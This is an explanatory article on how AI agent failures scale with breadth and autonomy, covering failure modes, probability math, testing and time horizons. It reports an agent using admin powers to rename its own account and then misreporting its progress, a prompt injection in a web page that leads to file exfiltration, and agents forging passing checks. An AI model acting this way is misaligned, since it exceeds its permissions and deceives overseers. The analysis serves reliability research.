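# How failures of AI agents grow with the breadth of their tasks and the autonomy they are given

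## What it means for an agent's failures to grow

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task and picks an action, such as a web search, a command or a message to a colleague. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action. With a chatbot, a person decides what to do after each answer, whereas an agent may make hundreds of such decisions in a row. Companies increasingly let agents work this way on broader tasks and with fewer checks, and many engineers and commentators warn that failures will then grow much faster than the tasks do. They call this growth "combinatorial" or "exponential". Both words have mathematical meanings, and whether they fit depends on what is being measured: the number of ways an agent can fail, how often it fails, or how much damage the failures do.

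### The loop, and a run that went wrong

Most agents follow a pattern that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces to ReAct, a method from 2023. The model writes a thought, takes an action and receives an observation of what the action did. A step is one action with its observation, and a run is one attempt at one task. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text the model reads, calls the tools and keeps the record. It also needs a rule for stopping. The AI company Anthropic, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, gives a maximum number of iterations as a common one. Anthropic also calls it crucial that an agent gets "ground truth" from its environment at each step, because the agent can judge its progress only by the results of its actions.

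*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which that feedback did not help. The agent worked in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent used its administrator's login to rename its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository or started the server, and its account still had the wrong name.

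Twice during the run, results on the agent's screen contradicted its belief that it had asked Alex, and both times the agent did not act on them. Wang and colleagues analyze such cases using three terms from the study of dependable computers. A fault is a possible cause (here, the decision to rename an account). An error is an incorrect state, such as the false belief that Alex had the message. A failure is a violation of the task's requirements. Many errors never become failures because the agent notices and repairs them.

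A failure rate means little until somebody says whether the task's requirements cover only the outcome or also the actions along the way. Suppose the other colleague had replied with the location and the agent had started the server. A check of the server alone would have recorded a success, although nobody had authorised the agent to edit user accounts.

### The claim

The strong form of the claim is that failures grow combinatorially or exponentially as agents become both broader and more autonomous. On this view, the ways of going wrong multiply with breadth because the agent handles many tools and many kinds of material, any of which can interact with any other. Mistakes also compound when the agent works autonomously, because nobody is there to catch them before it carries on.

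*The Prompt Surface Area Problem*, a May 2026 post on an engineering blog, argues that each tool a developer adds to an agent can combine with every tool already there. An agent that can read files, for example, could leak them by email once it can also send email. The post concludes that a "combinatorial explosion of agent trajectories" (the full sequences of actions and results in a run) makes complete testing infeasible. Nageswaran, India's chief economic adviser, goes further in *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*, a newspaper column giving his personal views. He writes that the space of failures "cannot be enumerated" because the possible interactions are effectively infinite.

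Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the best-known proponent of the view that failures grow exponentially. In early 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*, he said that if a model has a 1% error rate and plans over 5,000 steps, the 1% "compounds like compound interest". Serokell, a software company that builds agents, writes in its blog post *The Real Limits of AI Agents in 2025* that small mistakes at each step "grow exponentially over time", and concludes that full autonomy is impossible at scale.

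None of this is evidence of a growth law. The two blog posts show how practitioners talk, and Hassabis was giving an illustration. Nageswaran, however, was responding to real failures in *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking agents that had email accounts and could run commands. The experiment documented 11 breaches, but it tested only one set-up, so we can't infer how that number would change with more tools or less supervision.

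Researchers tend to word the matter more carefully. *Agents of Chaos* itself describes the risks from autonomy and access as "qualitatively new" because a small misunderstanding can turn into an irreversible action. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil-society groups, writes of "new, compounding failure modes". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a space of reachable trajectories that "expands rapidly with task length". None of these phrases specifies a rate. Albayaydh and colleagues come closest, concluding from 27 papers that failure "compounds non-linearly with task length", but this rules out only a straight line, since a curve that flattens out is also non-linear.

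### Three quantities under one word

"Failures" in these statements covers three different things.

- The number of possible failure modes: how many distinct ways a run can go wrong, whether or not any of them ever happens.
- The failure probability: the chance that a run does not meet its task's requirements.
- The expected damage: the probability of each kind of failure times its cost, added up over all the kinds.

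*The Prompt Surface Area Problem* moves through all of these quantities in a single argument. It starts with combinations of tools, which are possible failure modes, and then discusses agents that start misbehaving at six or seven tools, which is a matter of probability. It then turns to "blast radius", an engineers' term for the most damage an agent could do. This is different from expected damage, since the worst case may be very unlikely. The argument treats the other quantities as if they must grow with the number of possible failure modes, but they need not.

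An agent can gain new ways to fail while failing less often and doing less damage. Suppose an agent reads travel receipts and fills in expense claim forms, and a clerk checks every form. Its designers can think of four ways for it to go wrong. It fails in 20% of runs, and each failure costs $5 of the clerk's time, so the expected damage is $1 a run. The designers then give it a calendar and a feed of exchange rates. It can now open the wrong trip or use yesterday's rate, so their list of failure modes grows to six. But it no longer has to guess dates and currencies, so it fails in only 10% of runs, and the expected damage falls to 50 cents a run.

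Then the company buys a better model, dismisses the clerk and lets the agent pay claims directly. Failures drop again, to 5% of runs. But each failure now sends money to the wrong place and costs $200 on average, so expected damage rises to $10 a run, twenty times what it was. Judged by failure rate alone, both changes would look like improvements.

Another weakness of counting failure modes is that the count depends on who draws up the list. Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than sixty named error categories from their 27 papers, then merged them into six clusters. This cut the count about tenfold without making the agents any safer, and they concede that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently.

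### What the growth words mean

Growth is linear when each added unit adds the same amount. It is polynomial when the total follows a fixed power of the number of units, such as its square, so each doubling of the units multiplies a large total by roughly the same factor. Growth is exponential when each added unit multiplies the total by the same factor. The term "combinatorial" is less precise because it covers any count of ways to choose or arrange things, and these counts can grow at very different rates, as counting the possible uses of a set of tools shows.

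| Growth | What it counts | 5 tools | 10 tools | 20 tools | 40 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: n | Single tools | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Polynomial: n(n − 1)/2 | Pairs of tools | 10 | 45 | 190 | 780 |
| Exponential: 2ⁿ | Selections of any size, including none | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| Factorial: n! | Orders in which to use every tool once | 120 | about 3.6 million | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

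The last three rows are all combinatorial. With forty tools, a team could test all 780 pairs in an afternoon of computing, but nobody will ever test every ordering. So a "combinatorial explosion" could make testing tedious or impossible, depending on which combinations matter. The blog post's example is the milder kind, since a sixth tool that can interact with each of five existing tools adds five pairs, which is polynomial growth.

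A probability cannot keep growing as the steeper rows describe, because it cannot exceed 100%. If an agent fails in 1% of runs and each new tool doubles that rate, it will fail in 64% of runs after six more tools. A seventh tool could not double the rate again, because that would make it 128%.

Compounding error makes an agent's chance of success decay exponentially, rather than making its chance of failure grow exponentially. With Hassabis's 1% error rate, and assuming that every step carries the same independent risk and no error gets repaired, the chance of an error-free run of n steps is 0.99 to the power n. The chance of failure is then 9.6% at 10 steps, 18.2% at 20, 63.4% at 100 and 86.6% at 200. It rises fastest at the start and then slows, whereas compound interest speeds up, so a closer comparison is a savings account that loses 1% at every step. At 5,000 steps, the chance of success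 under these assumptions is far below one in a trillion. Wang and colleagues treat the formula as only a baseline, since real agents can recover from errors and real errors are not independent.

Unlike a probability, damage is not capped at 1, so it could in principle grow exponentially for much longer. The agent's access limits how much damage it can do. For example, an agent with a $500 spending limit cannot overspend by $10,000, no matter how many tools it has.

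### Measuring breadth and autonomy

Breadth is the number of different subtasks, tools, domains and sources of information that a task combines. These can be counted, at least roughly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a framework for investigating agent failures, sorts an agent's circumstances into the task definition, the tools and the information the agent draws on, and an investigator can count items under each heading.

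*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests one part of breadth by varying the number of tools available to an agent, and separately varies the number of turns a task needs. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, fell from 78.2 with one tool to 62.3 with seven, and from 82.3 on one-turn tasks to 51.2 on seven-turn tasks. The paper concludes from the steeper second drop that long tasks are the bigger problem. That is plausible, but tools and turns have no common unit, so the two drops are hard to compare directly. Varying them separately is still useful, because a task can be broad but short, or narrow but long. The loss from adding tools was real but moderate, at about 16 points for seven times as many tools.

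One of the two parts of autonomy is how far the agent goes without a person. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure this by how much an agent completes between points of user involvement. Whoever deploys the agent decides this, so the same model on the same task can have high autonomy in one company and low autonomy in another. Across 695 documented incidents, they found 12 failure modes. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy, though in different forms, so at that level of detail more autonomy did not mean more kinds of failure. Incident records cannot show whether autonomy makes failure more or less likely, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

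The other part of autonomy is what the agent has permission to change. The office agent had administrator powers but only needed to send one chat message. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, an agent that only advises mostly wastes time and misleads people when it fails, while one that can act makes unsafe changes that somebody has to undo. The survey describes this as a qualitative rule, not a measurement. Concern about such damage is also part of why *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building fully autonomous agents.

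Breadth and autonomy can vary independently. An agent that pays one kind of invoice without approval is narrow and autonomous. A research assistant that reads fifty databases but only drafts text for its user is broad and has little autonomy. Any test of whether breadth and autonomy multiply each other's effects on failures must include agents of both kinds.

### How long is a task?

Claims about compounding also need a measure of length, and the available measures can disagree. Wang, Wen and colleagues list loop iterations, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), clock time and changes to outside systems, among others. The office run was long by some of these measures, with 98 actions in 22 minutes. But it made only two changes to outside systems, the new account name and the misdirected message, and those two caused the harm. Benchmarks also differ in the kind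 of length they test. Runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, can exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, fixes the clock time at up to eight hours.

A worse problem with counting steps is that failure itself makes a run longer. An agent that keeps retrying can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. A plot of failures against steps will then show that longer runs fail more often, partly because failing agents take more steps.

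Human working time avoids this because it depends on the task rather than on how the agent carries it out. Researchers measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, however many steps the agent takes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to report that agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Human working time can differ greatly from the time the agent takes. According to One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, the research group Epoch found that the model Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours, built a software package that would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The wide range shows a weakness of the measure, which relies on estimates of how fast people work.

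An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The evaluation group METR introduced the measure in 2025. Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, run agents on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against human time, and find the point where the curve crosses 50%. In the 2025 results that Albayaydh and colleagues summarise, agents almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes and succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks over four hours, so the horizon lay somewhere between. Newer agents do far better, but the definition is the same. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, for the kinds of task in the test. The two hours are the expert's working time, not the agent's, and the agent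 can still fail at shorter tasks. A user who needs success 99 times in 100 has to limit the agent to much shorter tasks.

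## Counting the ways an agent can go wrong

The arithmetic behind the word "combinatorial" is sound. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs and 120 triples of tools that might interfere with each other. If order matters and tools can be reused, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences of five calls. With 40 tools, every count is much larger.

| What is counted | 10 tools | 40 tools | Increase |
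|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 780 | 17-fold |
| Triples | 120 | 9,880 | 82-fold |
| Sequences of five calls | 100,000 | about 102 million | 1,024-fold |

The counts in all three rows grow polynomially with the number of tools. The number of sequences grows exponentially with task length, because each further call multiplies it by 10 for the smaller agent and by 40 for the larger one. Adding tools therefore makes this exponential growth steeper.

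The same holds for plans, which form a tree with one branch for each action the agent could take next. With b options at each of d steps, the tree has bᵈ complete paths. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied agent runs that averaged 33 steps on command-line tasks. With only two sensible options at each step, a 33-step run has about 8.6 billion possible paths.

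Ordinary software has this problem too. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a sequence of n if-statements has 2ⁿ possible paths. With 270 if-statements, there may be more paths than atoms in the universe, and aircraft run on programs with far more branches than that.

The number of paths is also a poor measure of the number of failure modes, because most paths work and a single path can fail in several ways. Many paths are effectively the same, since it rarely matters whether an agent reads file A before file B. The NIST guide describes a test procedure with eight steps, such as starting a laptop and plugging in devices. The steps have 40,320 possible orders, but only about 7,000 are both valid and meaningfully different. A list of tool sequences can also hide differences,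 because it leaves out what the agent writes in each call. For example, "send an email" covers every possible email.

### Why more paths need not mean more failures

Each run takes exactly one path, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1 however many there are. If pᵢ is the chance that a run takes path i, and fᵢ is the chance that it fails on that path, the failure probability is the sum of pᵢ × fᵢ, which is a weighted average of the fᵢ. Adding thirty tools may create a thousand times as many paths, but the average path becomes a thousand times less likely. The failure probability rises only if the agent fails more often, on average, on the paths it now takes than on those it took before.

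The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure from a list is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose each of the 102 million five-call sequences has a 1 in 100 billion chance of both occurring and ending in failure. Together they add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the failure probability. If the same agent misreads a date in 5% of runs and fails as a result, that one error is about fifty times as likely to cause a failure as all the sequences combined.

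But if the failures were less rare, at 1 in a billion each, the same sequences could contribute as much as 10%. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how rare failures add up, though they tested small models that answer questions about pictures instead of testing agents. They altered each picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, and tried all 400 combinations. They then looked at the questions that two Qwen models, made by Alibaba, had answered correctly under each alteration alone. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, yet 26–29% of the questions failed under at least one combination.

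A user who met one of these combinations at random would seldom see a failure, although more than a quarter of the questions failed in at least one combination. The failures clustered on fragile questions. If they had occurred independently at a rate of 0.6%, about 91% of the questions would have failed at least once.

This assumes that nobody is steering the agent towards the rare paths. *The Prompt Surface Area Problem* adds a web browser to the agent that could leak files by email. One instruction planted in a web page could make the agent find private data and send it out. That sequence might never occur in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows about it can try it every day. The union bound still holds, but such attacks raise the tiny probabilities that kept the sum small.

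### How many conditions have to coincide

A bug usually causes a failure only under certain conditions. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the failure depends on two conditions, and a tester who tries every pair of settings will find the bug. A bug that depended on ten conditions would be nearly impossible to find this way.

That example comes from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, who counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. One condition was enough for 67% of the failures. Testing every pair of conditions would have caught 93%, and every triple 98%. They compared these results with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to analyze, testing pairs would have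 exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated one needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

Most failures need one or two conditions, and progressively fewer need three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. If the rule holds, nearly all the combinations in a "combinatorial explosion" are harmless, or fail only because they contain a smaller combination that fails by itself.

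Error reports may give a biased sample because they cover only failures that somebody noticed, and a bug that needs eight conditions might stay hidden for years. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly answers this concern by citing several studies in which tests of all four- to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But exhaustive testing is possible only on fairly small systems, and Kuhn concedes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* that the evidence is not conclusive.

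Testing all pairs of inputs worked less well on the old system most like an agent, NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, than on the medical devices. The spacecraft's software planned and carried out operations without human intervention. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the tests found over 80% of certain bugs in the planner, but only about half of those in the interfaces and in the engine that ran the plans.

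The number of conditions also does not affect how bad the failure is. On the warship USS Yorktown, a single zero in a database field caused a division by zero, which crashed the network and disabled the ship.

### Covering arrays

If no bug needs more than three conditions, a tester only has to make sure every combination of three settings appears in some test. A covering array is a set of tests that does this. It works because one test can cover many combinations.

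Suppose a word processor has 10 text effects, such as bold and underline, each of which can be on or off. Testing every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests. Testing every combination of any three effects takes far fewer. There are 120 ways to choose three effects, and each triple has eight on-off patterns, so there are 960 patterns to cover. Each test sets all 10 effects and therefore covers 120 patterns at once. Eight tests would be enough if no two covered the same pattern, and the array in the NIST guide by Kuhn and colleagues covers all 960 patterns in 13.

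The number of tests grows roughly as vᵗ log n, where n is the number of settings, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of settings that must coincide. Because the growth in n is logarithmic, adding settings requires few extra tests. A panel with 34 switches has 17 billion possible positions, but 33 tests cover every combination of positions for any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four.

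Similar arrays exist for the order of events, when each event happens once. With 10 events, 14 tests are enough to put any three of them in every possible order. With 40 events, 32 tests are enough, although the number of ordered triples rises from 720 to 59,280. For orders of four events, the number of tests rises from 72 to 198. Testers could cope with the number of tools if that were the only difficulty with agents.

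Adding values to each input increases the number of tests much more than adding inputs does. With 20 inputs of 10 values each, covering every combination of values for any four inputs takes around 20,000 tests, and the guide advises testers to limit each input to 8 or 10 values. Somebody also has to know the right result for every test, which is easy if the test is whether a program crashes but hard if an agent has written a market analysis.

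### Does the rule hold for agents?

Agents read language, which has far more than 8 or 10 possible values. Testers of ordinary software handle large ranges by grouping values that the program should treat alike. If a door opens only for staff between 9 and 5, then 10:20 and 2:33 belong in one group because the same rule in the specification covers both. But no specification defines which English sentences an agent will treat alike. According to *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an ambiguous parameter or a pair of conflicting instructions can be enough to make an agent take an unsafe action without first asking for confirmation.

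Evaluators also have many things to vary. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, lists them for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The user may be a novice, make typing errors or ask about something that isn't true. The documents may be badly scanned, out of date or in conflict with each other. She concludes that even the simplest such system soon has more factors than anyone can test, so evaluators have to set priorities.

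The interaction rule can hold and still save little work if each factor has many values and the model reacts differently to each. In Wan and Wang's picture questions, a failure needed only two alterations, one to the picture and one to the question. But each alteration came in 20 versions, so covering every pair of versions took all 400 tests. Wan and Wang also built covering arrays of just 25 tests by treating the type and strength of each alteration as separate settings, but these found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest alterations found 65–68% with the same number of tests, and an order based on where other models had failed did best, at about 80%.

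*TestifAI* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. On five classification benchmarks (four image, one text), tests that made one or two changes at a time predicted robustness to combinations of three and four changes with little error. The two results are compatible because predicting how robust a model is across many combinations is easier than finding every input with a weak spot. Neither study tested agents.

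An agent's behavior also depends on everything it has read and done earlier in the run. NIST later acknowledged that ordinary combinatorial testing has shortcomings when a system's response depends on its current state as well as its inputs. Developers already struggle to test this kind of behavior. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how well existing tests cover the model-dependent branches in the code of the harness, the software around the model. The tests fully covered half of the branches that enforce policies, but only 22% of those that depend on the agent's context and 18% of those that depend on generated content.

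The most direct evidence of gaps in agent testing comes from Chen and colleagues, who wrote rules that stopped the unsafe behavior in the test cases of three existing safety benchmarks. They then had a language model invent new cases by varying the chains of tool calls and the users' circumstances. Agents given the rules still did something unsafe in more than 20% of the new cases, and the share kept rising as the researchers generated more cases.

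That shows the benchmarks were incomplete, but not that new failures would keep appearing indefinitely, because a curve that is still rising may level off later. The language model was also searching for failures, so the 20% is not a failure rate in normal use. The main experiments used small models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also didn't count how many conditions had to coincide before an agent failed, which is the count needed to test the interaction rule.

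### What kinds of mistakes agents make

Agents may have billions of possible paths and still make the same few kinds of mistakes. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the mistakes, and a language model sorted the 6,967 from software engineering and computer use into 88 categories, grouped into 10 families. The model also classified each mistake as new or caused by an earlier one.

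| Family | Share of all mistakes | Fresh mistakes within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid command | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Judging its own progress | 4.3% | 19% |
| Stopping too early or too late | 2.7% | 62% |
| Checking the work | 2.6% | 43% |
| Reading results | 1.5% | 51% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% |
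| Form and content of the answer | 0.9% | 68% |

Action and planning mistakes make up 69% of the total, and the five rarest families together make up less than 9%. The families are more reliable than the individual categories, because when a second model sorted the mistakes, its labels matched the first model's fairly well by family but poorly by exact category.

Action mistakes are the most common kind, but a run more often starts to go wrong with a mistake in reasoning or planning. Action mistakes made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of the first mistakes in a run, while reasoning and planning mistakes made up 35% of the total and 46% of the first mistakes. For instance, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed may then issue one invalid command after another. Rahman and colleagues conclude that most action mistakes are symptoms of earlier ones. This is right, but action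 mistakes are so numerous that they still include the largest group that did not result from earlier mistakes, about 1,100, compared with about 770 in planning and 520 in reasoning.

The first mistake in a failed run may not have caused the failure. In 343 runs the agent made a mistake and still solved the task, although first mistakes more often persisted to the end. About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

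The researchers fixed the codebook's 88 categories before they sorted any mistakes, so the count could never have passed 88, however many runs they examined. That thousands of mistakes fell into only 78 of these categories is therefore not good evidence against combinatorial growth. The number of categories in any such list also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries. "Wrong parameters" covers every wrong value an agent could give to any command, and HORIZON, another taxonomy of agent failures, has only seven categories.

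To measure growth in the kinds of failure, researchers would have to add to their list of categories whenever they met a new kind, then compare how fast the list grew for narrow and broad agents. The closest evidence here is the 48 mistakes (0.7%) that fitted no category. Sorting these by hand revealed a type of failure the researchers had not anticipated, in which agents faked success by forging a passing check or simulating a finished run.

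### What testing in advance can establish

Combinatorial growth limits how much anyone can test before an agent is deployed. At one minute per test, trying all 102 million five-call sequences would take one machine about 195 years, though a large company could split the work among a few thousand machines. With ten calls there are about 10¹⁶ sequences, and testing them all would take 20 billion machine-years. These estimates assume that each sequence is tried only once, with a single wording for each call.

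Estimating how often the agent fails is much easier, because the number of tests needed is the same whether the agent has ten possible paths or 10¹⁶. If it completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, its failure probability on tasks of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The sample must resemble the agent's real work, so a developer who adds tools or lets in a new kind of user has to test the agent on a new sample.

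Sampling works worst for the most damaging failures. By the same calculation, ruling out a failure that happens once in a million runs takes about three million clean runs, and no random sample of ordinary tasks will rule out a failure that an attacker is looking for a way to cause. A company that could not survive one such failure would do better to limit what the agent can spend or delete than to add more tests.

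## Constant risk at every step

Hassabis's example of compounding errors is one case of the simplest model of a long task, in which the agent must get N steps right, each with the same probability p, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and the whole task with probability pᴺ. With his 1% error rate, p is 99%, and longer tasks turn out like this:

| Steps | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Average attempts per success |
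|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 39.5% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 86.6% | 7.5 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 99.3% | 152 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% | about 23,000 |

For short tasks, the chance of failure grows almost in a straight line. With a 1% risk at each step, it reaches 9.6% after ten steps. This is slightly less than 10%, the sum of the risks, because a run that has already failed cannot fail again. After 100 steps, only 37% of runs are still intact, so the next step adds just 0.37 percentage points to the chance of failure, compared with a full point for the first step.

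Unlike the chance of failure, the average number of attempts needed to finish a task grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that completes each step with probability p and starts over after each failure needs 1/pᴺ attempts on average to finish N steps. If p is 99%, every additional 69 steps roughly doubles that number, and an agent fails a 500-step task an average of 151 times before succeeding. Whether that many failures are acceptable depends on what a failed attempt does. Failed attempts to write a program waste computing time, but failed attempts to pay an invoice could empty the account.

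On the 500-step task, running 152 attempts to the end takes about 76,000 steps. The total is this high only because the agent starts again from the beginning after each failed attempt. If a checker caught every error immediately and the agent could redo just the step that went wrong, the task would take about 505 steps.

### From accuracy per step to length of task

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can take on when a user needs a success rate of s. Solving pᴺ = s for N gives ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

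| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

For small error rates, the 50% length (the number of steps at which an agent has an even chance of success) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Hassabis's 5,000-step plan would almost certainly fail with an error in every 100 steps, but it would have an even chance with one in every 7,200.

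This makes progress easy to underestimate. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps. But Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the length of the tasks an agent can complete can keep doubling while the gains in accuracy per step shrink. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length, and so does going from 99.5% to 99.75%.

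Sinha and colleagues also tested how many simple steps models could carry out. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named a series of words and asked for the sum of their numbers. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. If accuracy per step stayed constant, as the formula assumes, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in that accuracy would explain the gap. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, because in their other experiments accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

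### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's measurements, using minutes of human work instead of steps. Let λ be the hazard rate, which here means the chance of failing in each minute of work that a human expert would need. If we cut a task of t minutes into n equal pieces, each piece carries a risk of about λt/n, and the agent gets through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches

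S(t) = exp(−λt).

Statisticians call S(t) a survival curve because it gives the chance that something has not yet failed by time t. The curve falls to 50% at t = ln(2)/λ, which is the agent's 50% time horizon.

That horizon is also a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has done ten hours' worth of work without failing is as likely to fail in the next hour's worth as one that has just started.

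Constant risk at every step explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't be expected to do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

The half-life also fixes the horizon at every other success rate. The horizon at success rate s is ln(s)/ln(0.5) times the half-life.

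| Success rate needed | Horizon as a share of the half-life | With a half-life of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 42 seconds |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months. Ord estimated that at that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. That lag is about six doublings, so it would be shorter if the horizon doubled faster.

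### How well the half-life fitted

METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve with two parameters to each agent's results. For six of the agents, Ord fitted an exponential curve to the same data, with the half-life as its only parameter. His curve matched the data about as well as METR's overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred it because it is simpler.

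Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant, its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the results were.

He had not run a formal statistical comparison of the two curves, and he claimed only that the data gave no good reason to assume anything more complicated than a constant hazard rate. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can ruin the attempt, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. He did not know whether the pattern would hold for other work, because software could score all of METR's tasks automatically and none of them involved other agents.

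A constant hazard rate did not fit METR's data on humans either. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting their mistakes. But Ord noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern, because the weaker ones fail early and mostly the stronger ones remain to finish the long tasks.

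In February 2026, Toby Ord updated the web version of *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* to accept a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, which shows that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. If so, the table overstates how long a task agents can complete with high reliability. Of two agents with the same 50% horizon, the one that takes more of its risk early will have a shorter 99% horizon. Claude's horizon of 15 minutes was likewise shorter than the predicted 19.

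Halving the hazard rate throughout a task doubles the horizon at every success rate only if the hazard rate is constant. If the rate falls as the task goes on, halving it more than doubles every horizon, because the added work comes later in the task, when the rate is lower. The web version also states, incorrectly, that the doubling holds whatever the shape of the survival curve.

### Breaking the assumptions

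The formula pᴺ is arithmetically correct, but it relies on five assumptions, and real tasks violate all of them.

The formula applies when every step must succeed, but many tasks can be completed in more than one way. Suppose an agent needs a sales figure that appears in three different reports, and each download fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. The agent fails only if all three downloads fail, which happens 0.1% of the time. If it needed all three reports, it would fail 27% of the time.

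Wrong steps can even lead to right answers. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined the working that language models wrote out for problems such as long multiplication. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of their correct answers came with at least one error in the working. Treating every answer with such an error as wrong would have badly underestimated the success rate. The researchers suspected that the models had partly memorized the answers.

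Risk also varies from step to step. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained models to find a route through a star-shaped network, in which several paths lead out from the center and only one reaches the goal. The first move is hard because the model has to look ahead to see which path is right. After that, each point has only one connection leading outward, so the model only has to follow it. Nearly all the risk is in the first move, so doubling the path's length would not come close to squaring the chance of success.

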